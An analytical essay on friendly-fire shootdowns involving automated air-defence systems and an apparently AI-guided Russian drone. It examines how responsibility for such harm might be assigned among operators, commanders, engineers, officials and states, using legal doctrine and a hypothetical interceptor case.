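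On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's screen displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for it. The aircraft had not answered friend-or-foe queries. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, according to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004.

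The board traced the false label to the software's criteria. These were broad enough to include a descending jet because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been narrower.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also knew less than they should have about the aircraft around them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the Tornado's label as its path shifted.

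Ground crew had checked the transponder before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The cause is still not fully understood, though a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit seemed most likely. According to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, the inquiries found failures on all sides.

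On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently as a precaution. But the system was in automatic mode, in which it would fire at a missile threat once the launchers were ready. It fired, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18.

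This shootdown comes closer to a conflict between commands than the others discussed here. The officer wanted to prepare to fire, while the software was set to fire automatically. If Scharre's account is right, the officer's order removed the last barrier to a launch that he may not have intended. Still, the software had nothing to fire at until the false track appeared.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report, and a short public summary appeared in 2005. The board found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly and that Patriot units shared too little information with other air defences. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft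 flew about 41,000 sorties.

If the software mistook even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended more human involvement and control. Its public summary doesn't reconstruct either shootdown second by second, so the British findings on the Tornado are much more useful for studying how a particular label led to a shot.

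### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Navy published a redacted investigation in December 2025, a year after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The jet came from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was supposed to protect. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived.

The strike group had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crews expected. Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the 152-page investigation, reports that two jets approaching the carrier were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile and fired. About a minute later, they fired at the second jet, whose pilot estimated that the missile passed one or two plane-lengths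 behind it. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The ship's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists faults including outdated friend-or-foe returns and returns that did not match the shared radar picture. Link 16, the data link for exchanging positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

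According to TWZ, the sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was faulty. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the crew think there is a 1 in 20 chance that a contact is a missile. A missile never answers a friend-or-foe query. If working equipment gets an answer from 98 percent of friendly jets, silence raises the chance of a missile to about 72 percent. If a fault means that only half of friendly jets appear to answer, silence raises it to less than 10 percent, but a crew unaware of the fault would still put it at about 72 percent.

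People also failed to stop the engagement. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that a battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An order within seconds might have prevented the second launch. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This conflict between human commands began after the misidentification and the first shot, so it didn't cause the loss of the first jet.

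The investigation put most of the blame on the captain. It found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). It also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors challenging doubtful decisions) on the cruiser. These failures were real; Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the summary doesn't mention the equipment faults, although a senior officer told reporters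 that the friend-or-foe problem affected more than cruisers, and the Navy had by then spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

The published version withholds names, punishments and many conclusions. Press accounts of it describe the captain's decision. They do not mention an automatic engagement or indicate that a rule favouring the "safest" command selected the shot.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

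No public inquiry has yet explained the friendly-fire losses of the 2026 Iran campaign. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026, updated 5 October) lists 81 lost or damaged US aircraft and attributes only three of the losses, the F-15Es over Kuwait, to friendly fire. All six crew members survived. The list gives no findings on the cause. It draws on an inspector general's report that assessed certain equipment losses between April and June, after the shootdown.

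CENTCOM announced on 2 March that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the US F-15s by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not specify whether the missiles that hit the jets came from the ground or from another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

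The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18. Binnie (2026) calls this claim uncorroborated in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. The Iranian pilots in Binnie's report claim their low-level raid on a US base confused the Kuwaitis. They spoke on state television with their faces hidden and had an obvious interest in taking credit.

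*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open in late September. Investigators would need Kuwaiti records of the fighter's displays, its orders and its ground controllers' radio traffic, as well as transponder data from the American jets. The public evidence establishes that the engagement was a mistake, but without those records nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the pilot misidentified the jets, received a wrong order or missed an order to stop.

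### The Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit the wall of a building instead and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators could examine wreckage and a computer but not interview the people who had launched the drone.

Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that investigators found the drones used in the attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found that the drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that can run image-recognition software. Officials said the module from the attack was not encrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images, which the drone compared with the ground below to stay on course. They could also read code showing which kinds of object the drone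 had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

This is strong evidence of the target class and of the drone's independence from radio. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026). A missing antenna doesn't rule out every link to an operator, since operators can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable. Investigators would need to confirm that the wreckage contained no cable spool. The computer doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because similar hardware could run software that finishes an attack on a target chosen by a human.

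The public cannot check all the evidence. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that both drones contained its modules. Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Ukraine is also a party to the war, so an independent examination of the fatal drone's module would strengthen the finding.

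The code could not show what the people who sent the drone knew or intended. Kramer says they programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where it most likely chose the tanks by itself. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says they sent it to an area without designating a target. In Kramer's account, people had already chosen a site used by civilians and the software chose only which part of it to hit, whereas in the other account the software had a larger role. Mission orders or the programmed destination might show which account is right, but a list of the objects the software could recognise can't.

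Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in its trials. It is unclear whether the tanks were the intended target or just convenient objects for a test. The code doesn't show whether anyone considered the people nearby, what orders the launch crew had received, or whether a commander had approved the target class.

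The public evidence also does not explain why the drone hit the wall. Its navigation may have drifted, or its software may have steered badly towards something it had recognised. A decision log with the camera images, scores and steering commands could distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has published one. There is no evidence that the drone received conflicting commands or selected a "safest" option. It appears to have missed while following its instruction to find and attack a type of object.

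### Misidentification and priority rules

| Case | What the machine indicated | What people did | What the records settled | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Airliner climbing, civilian code | Reported a descending F-14 and fired | The airliner was climbing | Why several people reported a descent |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile, no friendly reply | Fired in self-defence | The missile criteria were too broad | Exactly why the transponder did not answer |
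| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Ordered launchers to "ready" in automatic mode | The missile was a false track | What produced the false track |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets "unknown", with faulty friend-or-foe data | Took a jet for a missile, fired, and were slow to cease fire | Equipment faults and poor coordination both contributed | Many conclusions, and any punishments |
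| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | A Kuwaiti fighter probably fired | Kuwaiti forces shot the jets down | Why they did so |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Code for a target class including propane tanks | Sent the drone towards a petrol station | What the drone was trained to attack | What the senders knew and intended |

Misidentification was the main cause of the Vincennes, Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns, and poor coordination made the errors harder to catch on Gettysburg and in the Patriot battery. The F/A-18 was shot down in 2003 after a false track appeared and an officer gave an order whose effect in automatic mode the officer may not have expected. The public record attributes none of these losses to software that chose the "safest" of several conflicting commands.

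Investigators can replay an incident to test whether the fault lay in the label or the priority rule. In the Gettysburg case, if they leave the jet labelled as a "missile" and change the rule to favour the safest option, the system will probably still recommend firing, because a missile threatens everyone on the carrier. If they correct the label to "friendly", no sensible priority rule permits the shot, so working friend-or-foe equipment might have saved the jet.

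The Tornado is a less clear-cut case because its label also determined which rule applied. Once the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire in self-defence after less careful identification than they would have given an aircraft. Narrower criteria would have prevented the false label. A stricter self-defence rule might have prevented the shot even with that label, but it would have left the battery more exposed to a real missile.

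No shootdown has been publicly traced to a "safest option" rule, but that doesn't prove such rules are harmless in combat, because militaries usually classify their engagement rules and the Navy redacted many of its conclusions about Gettysburg. The clearest public evidence that the ranking of commands affected an outcome still comes from accidents outside combat, such as the Watchkeeper crashes, where investigators could publish the order of priority between the crew's commands and the computer's.

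## Deciding who is responsible

An inquiry can establish which rule a weapon followed without settling who should answer for the result. A person may deserve moral blame, a court may convict someone, or a government or company may have to pay compensation. These forms of responsibility require different evidence and often fall on different parties.

Suppose an army uses interceptor drones to guard a fuel depot in an allied country. The colonel in charge has ordered them to stop any attack drone before it reaches the depot, where 30 soldiers work. Air headquarters has ordered them not to intercept anything over the neighbouring town, because wreckage would fall on the streets. Both orders are lawful. An attack drone then crosses the town towards the depot, and an interceptor can only catch it above the houses, so the software can't obey both orders. Its priority rule ranks threats to friendly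 soldiers above airspace limits. The interceptor destroys the attack drone over a shopping street, and the wreckage kills three people.

A contractor's engineer had written that rule two years earlier. Most airspace limits exist to keep aircraft apart, and she hadn't considered that one might protect people on the ground.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine does harm and there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued for it roughly as follows:

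1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do. The operator answers for harm if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer does if it doesn't.
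3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for that behaviour.

Ordinarily, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, and its manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its settings since it left the factory.

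Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked who should stand trial. His argument starts from the premise that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He then rules out the three candidates:

- **The programmer** may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong target. And if the machine is truly autonomous, it can make choices that its programmer neither predicted nor controlled.
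- **The commander** accepts some risk by sending the machine into battle, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders don't determine what it does.
- **The machine** can't be responsible unless people can punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable weapon has.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do.

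The depot case has no responsibility gap under either argument. The interceptor followed a written rule, and Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct systems whose knowledge is stored as explicit rules. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough to artillery that the officer who orders their use remains responsible. Their arguments apply better to a learned classifier, but if its training stopped before deployment, someone can still decide whether its measured error rate is acceptable.

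Responsibility at the depot is hard to assign because the engineer knew the rule and the colonel knew the town, but no one knew both. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1996. It can arise even with a completely predictable machine, so banning software that learns wouldn't remove it.

### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is that the people who decide to deploy the system are responsible. Even Schieman, writing about Sparrow's argument, grants that people are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what lethal robots do if they let them loose. They can be responsible without predicting each action. If tests show that an interceptor resolves one conflict in 100 badly, an officer who sends it into 200 conflicts should expect about two bad results, even without knowing which conflicts will produce them.

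This reply works for a choice between two lawful orders if the officer knew they could conflict. The colonel had both orders on his desk. He may not have known which one the software would obey, but he could have asked, so he is at least responsible for deploying the drones without finding out.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Victims' families would then know who had accepted responsibility. The proposal also partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person volunteered. But it wouldn't make the software safer, and because criminal courts generally convict people for what they did and intended, volunteering wouldn't make someone guilty of a war crime.

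Several people can also share responsibility. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among its levels and limits the autonomy of those within it. If autonomous weapons operate inside that hierarchy, their creators and their military and civilian superiors can answer for what the weapons do.

Sharing responsibility suits the depot case well. A different ranking by the engineer would have saved the three people in the street, and so would a decision by the colonel to require approval for each interception. Both therefore contributed, and neither's share shrinks because the other also made a mistake. The practical weakness is that each can blame the other unless somebody has written down beforehand whose job it was to look for conflicts between orders.

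A third possibility is to make the state pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Matthias observes that societies already do something similar with blameless accidents by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. This helps the families most directly, but Sparrow thinks they are also entitled to know who was responsible and why.

### Command responsibility

Military law has long made commanders answer for crimes that they didn't personally commit. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out when this applies:

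- The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces that committed the crimes. International courts look for a real ability to prevent or punish them, so a title alone isn't enough.
- The commander knew that the forces were committing crimes or about to commit them, or should have known in the circumstances.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter for investigation and prosecution, as Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* explain.

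The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly.

Courts consider what the commander could realistically have done. In 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. They thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

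A machine fits poorly as a "subordinate" under Article 28, mainly because the article requires a crime. The interceptor can't commit one because it has no intentions, so there was no crime for the colonel to prevent. He can't punish it either. He can ground the interceptors and demand a correction, but that is closer to recalling a faulty car than to disciplining a soldier. According to *Duty of commanders* in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, commanders must also make sure that the people under them know the law, but an interceptor has only the limits that people put into its software.

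Control is also hard to establish. Unlike a soldier, who may disobey, the interceptor reliably follows its rule, but the colonel can't change that rule, and the contractor may be able to update it without going through him. Newton and Kuhlman argue that the legal idea of effective control relies on outdated notions of hierarchy. They wrote about loosely organised armed groups, but their criticism also seems to apply to a weapon whose behaviour depends on a company outside the chain of command.

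Article 28 still covers the people who work with the machine. If an operator deliberately sent interceptors to attack civilians and the colonel ignored reports of it, the colonel could be guilty under it, as any commander could.

### What the colonel could have known

What a commander should have known about a contractor's priority rule depends on what information reached the headquarters. Suppose page 212 of the interceptor's manual reads "protective tasks take precedence over airspace constraints". The colonel could have learned the rule there, but he would also have had to recognise the town limit as an "airspace constraint". If his training course did not cover that page, much of the fault lies with whoever designed the course.

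An earlier warning would be stronger evidence. Suppose an interceptor had crossed the same limit in an exercise six weeks before, and a staff officer had recorded it as a navigation error. The colonel would then have had a reason to investigate. But Article 28 concerns knowledge that someone is about to commit a crime, and the colonel would still have had no sign of that.

The contractor might instead have kept the ranking secret. In its article on US combat drones, the Lieber Institute lists the difficulty of validating proprietary algorithms and possible limits on transparency during legal reviews as remaining problems. Secrecy would excuse the colonel for not having read the rule, but not for never testing an interceptor with two conflicting orders in an exercise, which requires no access to the code.

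The test is more lenient for a civilian official who approves a weapon. The Rome Statute makes non-military superiors liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, as quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. An official would normally need to have seen a warning and ignored it, while even an unread report might count against a colonel. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, the test is whether superiors "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was coming, as the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) quotes it.

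### Direct liability and precaution

Someone who deliberately uses a drone to murder civilians is guilty as a direct perpetrator, without any need for a theory of subordinates. Lawyers, including Neha Jain, have looked for other existing doctrines that could close the responsibility gap. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses Jain's survey. One candidate is the rule that a person can commit a crime through someone who isn't criminally responsible, such as a young child. This partly answers Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, because an adult who sends a child to kill can be guilty of the killing.

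However, the rule applies only to someone with a guilty mind, which for most crimes in the Rome Statute means intent and knowledge. Carelessness isn't enough. The engineer made a poor assumption and the colonel failed to ask a question, but neither wanted civilians to die or knew that they would.

The duty of precaution is broader because people can breach it without committing a crime. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. The Protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so the duty covers the interception. According to the Lieber Institute's article, these rules apply to autonomous systems as they do to any other weapon.

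At the depot, a staff officer could have compared the two orders in an hour and asked the contractor which one the interceptors would obey. That seems feasible, so failing to do it may have breached the duty. The interception might still have been lawful, because three civilian deaths may not be excessive when the alternative was an attack on a fuel depot with 30 soldiers inside. When software chooses between two lawful orders, there may often be no crime, even if somebody plainly made a mistake.

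### States and contractors

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation for violations where warranted. Compensation doesn't depend on identifying a guilty soldier, but it does require showing a violation, so the depot families might get nothing if the interception was lawful.

States sometimes compensate victims' families without accepting legal liability. The United States did this in 1996, when it settled a case over the airliner that USS Vincennes had shot down and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The payment came almost eight years after the shootdown and depended on a government being willing to bring a case.

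In *War Torts* (2016), the lawyer Rebecca Crootof argued that states should answer for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime. A 1972 convention already sets a stricter rule for satellites and other space objects, under which the launching state must pay for the damage they do on the ground, regardless of fault. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

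Liability without fault is the best of the replies for the depot families, because they wouldn't have to prove a mistake or even a breach of the law. But it would be much harder to apply in war than in space. Satellites rarely fall on people, and their owners are usually easy to trace, whereas two armies firing over a town may both deny that a fragment was theirs. Paying compensation also doesn't settle who should correct the priority rule.

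Contractors have considerable protection in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter argued that its escape hatch had a faulty design. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
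2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

These conditions make the wording of the contract important. If the army asked only for an interceptor that "chooses the safest action", it arguably never approved a precise specification of the ranking, and the engineer's company would have a weaker defence. The defence would be stronger if an official had approved the ranking line by line. Careful government review makes the weapon safer, but it can also relieve the contractor of liability.

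A court might dismiss the families' claims. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of the Vincennes victims against both the government and companies involved in making Aegis, because US law bars such claims over combat activities. The army has more power over the contractor than the families do, because it can enforce the contract, withhold payment or buy elsewhere.

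### Moral hazard

Protection from liability can encourage carelessness. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for cases where someone takes greater risks because another party will bear the consequences. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a NASA paper by Morris, Maddalon and Miner, describes how an owner or seller can shift risk onto others by putting an autonomous system into use without accepting full responsibility for it. In the paper's example, a seller hides a drone's navigation problems from a student, who flies it over a parade, where it falls on a flute player.

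A contractor's incentive to test depends on how much of an accident's cost it would have to pay. Suppose the interceptor's maker could find the ranking problem with $2 million of extra tests. Without them, there is a one in ten chance of an accident costing $50 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. The tests save the maker money if it would pay for the whole accident, but not if it would pay only a fifth, because its own expected loss is then $1 million.

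People can also shift risk onto the machine by trusting it too much. Morris and colleagues warn that a more risk-averse system is not necessarily safer, because the people around it adjust their behaviour. They describe drivers in Arizona who lost patience with Waymo's cautious self-driving cars, including one who reported driving around them illegally.

The same could happen with a rule that favours the safest option. If friendly pilots learn that an interceptor always gives way to them, they may start cutting across its path, and risk a collision when it detects a threat that its rules rank above avoiding them. The word "safest" may also create a hazard, since a colonel who hears that the software always picks the safest action has less reason to ask whom it is safe for. Morris and colleagues call their paper speculative, and their Waymo evidence is anecdotal, so this is better treated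 as a risk to test for than as an established effect.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold the nearest human operator responsible for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

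One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Two pilots then moved their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. An Airbus adds the two inputs together unless a pilot presses a button to take priority. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back.

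The official report listed the crew's reactions, training and poor feedback from the aircraft among the causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots contributes to this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame.

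Her other cases include the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. An official preliminary report later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors still did not charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Morris and colleagues note that she had spent 36 percent of the drive watching a television show, so she wasn't blameless. The concept is most useful in cases like this, where the operator made a real mistake but people treat it as the whole explanation.

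Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians' only sign of a malfunction had been patients' reports of pain. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her cases make the pattern plausible, but she chose them to illustrate it, so they don't show how common it is.

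The depot's operator would be an obvious person to blame. Reporters would quickly learn that the soldier had an abort button and didn't press it, but they might take months to learn that the screen had shown the interception point for only four seconds.

### How people assign blame

Experiments are mixed on whether the public would blame the operator. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less, which fits Elish's account.

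In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about a weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. This is compatible with the car study, because the drivers there had made their own mistake and the humans in Sparrow's story had not. An operator probably faces the most blame after doing something visibly wrong, even if the mistake made little difference.

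*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) comes closest to studying a conflict between commands. Across three surveys, participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Among participants willing to judge the machines, more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. They blamed the human pilot less for launching than for cancelling, but didn't show the same pattern with the machines. The researchers suggest that people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command that can justify the launch.

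If that is right, many people would have accepted "I followed the colonel's order" from a human pilot who had intercepted the attack drone over the town. They might not accept the same justification for an interceptor that obeyed the same order. All these participants judged short invented stories, often with few technical details, so their answers are a better guide to first reactions than to what an inquiry or a court would decide.

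### Accepting responsibility in advance

Patients can write an advance care directive, which records the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes a military equivalent called an advance control directive. It is meant for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could pay attention throughout, and for many machines acting at once. The process would work roughly like this:

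1. A commander tests the system in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They slow fast decisions down and speed slow ones up, so that people can follow each one.
2. The team sets out what the system may do, what it may not do, and under which conditions.
3. The commander signs the directive and accepts responsibility for actions within it.
4. The system records what it does and passes the record to the commander when contact returns.
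5. The team uses the results to revise the plan for the next operation.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content: the system's capabilities, its operating conditions, authorised missions, legal duties, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, safety procedures, recovery of damaged machines, and records. A list of conflicting orders would be a sensible addition. Ten standing orders form 45 pairs, few enough for a team to go through in a day or two. Such a team could have ranked the town limit above the defence of the depot, or rejected that ranking and moved the interceptors.

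The most serious objection, which Devitt raises herself, is how advance care directives have performed in medicine. They have helped some patients, but there is much evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses develop in ways that nobody planned for, and battles are hardly more predictable. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few well-understood functions, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement, as a patient might. The second point is less reassuring when circumstances have changed and the directive is out of date.

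Devitt also accepts that a commander who receives misleading or partial information isn't truly free to agree, and so can't bear moral responsibility for the result. The directive's value therefore depends on what the contractor discloses. If the colonel had signed one that described the interceptor as "respecting all airspace limits", his signature would do very little to show that he was responsible. It could even make the moral crumple zone worse, since investigators could use the signed document to blame him.

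It is also unclear why one person should sign for a team's work. Devitt makes a comparison with self-driving cars, for which proposals in Australia would make the software company liable while its system is driving. She rejects that model for war because force is a political act, and other countries need to know which people are responsible for it. A reasonable compromise would be for the commander to sign for the mission and its limits, and for the contractor to sign a statement of how the software ranks conflicting orders, since each would be in a position to know what they were signing for.

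### Five roles at the depot

The table lists what each party to the depot incident knew, what they controlled and what duties they had. The approving official is a civilian who accepted the interceptor into service after it was tested on each type of order separately.

| Role | Knew | Controlled | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Where the interception would happen, four seconds beforehand | An abort button | An attempt to stop it if time allowed, and an honest account afterwards |
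| Commander (the colonel) | Both orders, and why the town limit existed | Where the interceptors stood, and whether they could fire without approval | A check on what they would do if the orders conflicted |
| Author of the rule (the engineer) | The ranking, but not what this limit was for | The order of the list and its description in the manual | A clear statement of her assumption about airspace limits |
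| Approving official | That nobody had tested the orders together | Whether the interceptor entered service | A demand for those tests, or a restriction on its use without them |
| State | All of this, but spread among people who never compared notes | Contracts, training, orders and money | An investigation, an explanation, a corrected rule and compensation |

The operator deserves the least blame, because four seconds was probably too short to react. If the screen had given 20 seconds' warning and the operator had been looking at a phone, the operator would deserve much more blame.

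The colonel bears more responsibility because he had weeks to think and was the only individual in the table who knew both orders, but his failure is understandable if the manual was obscure and nobody had reported a problem. The engineer made an ordinary design mistake and had never heard of the town it affected. She would bear considerably more responsibility if a colleague had pointed out that some limits protect people on the ground and she had not changed the ranking.

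Of the four individuals, the official is probably most to blame. The official's job included looking for gaps in the tests, there was no time pressure, and refusing approval would have kept the interceptor away from the town. This blame is moral and might justify dismissal, but it is very unlikely to support a criminal charge, since the official neither intended the deaths nor ignored a clear warning of a crime.

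The state should pay compensation, however blame is divided among individuals. The families can't be expected to work out which office misunderstood an airspace limit, and only the state can compel everyone else involved to hand over their records. The state should also look for causes beyond these roles. The officer at air headquarters who sent the town limit knew why it mattered, but the message format had no field for the reason, so the software received only the boundary.

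## Checking the systems from outside the chain of command

An army that investigates its own weapon has an interest in what it finds. Oversight bodies, such as legislatures, inspectors general and courts, examine the army from outside the chain of command. At the fuel depot, an outsider could have asked before the attack which of the two orders the interceptors would obey, or afterwards why nobody had known. Few outsiders can ask both questions, because each check happens at a different time and gives access to different records.

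| Check | When it happens | What the people doing it can examine | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Before a new weapon enters service | Specifications, intended uses, test results | Conflicts between two lawful orders |
| US senior approval | Before development and again before fielding | The same, plus designs and test plans | Exempt weapons and small later changes |
| Inspector general | Usually after a problem appears | Internal records, including classified ones | Choices that no log recorded |
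| Legislature | During budget work and after incidents | Reports, testimony, secret briefings | Technical details that members don't know to ask for |
| Court | After a lawsuit or criminal charge | Evidence that the parties can obtain | Secret evidence, and combat claims it must dismiss |
| International body | When states negotiate rules | Whatever governments volunteer | Individual weapons |

Military lawyers and approving officials usually work for the ministry buying the weapon. They are outside the unit that will use it, but much less independent than a judge.

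### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States don't have to publish these reviews, and few do.

Such a review could easily miss a bad priority rule. Both orders at the depot were lawful, so a lawyer who checked the interceptor's response to each separately would have found nothing wrong. To find the flaw, the lawyer would have had to ask what happens to a limit that protects civilians when another order outranks it.

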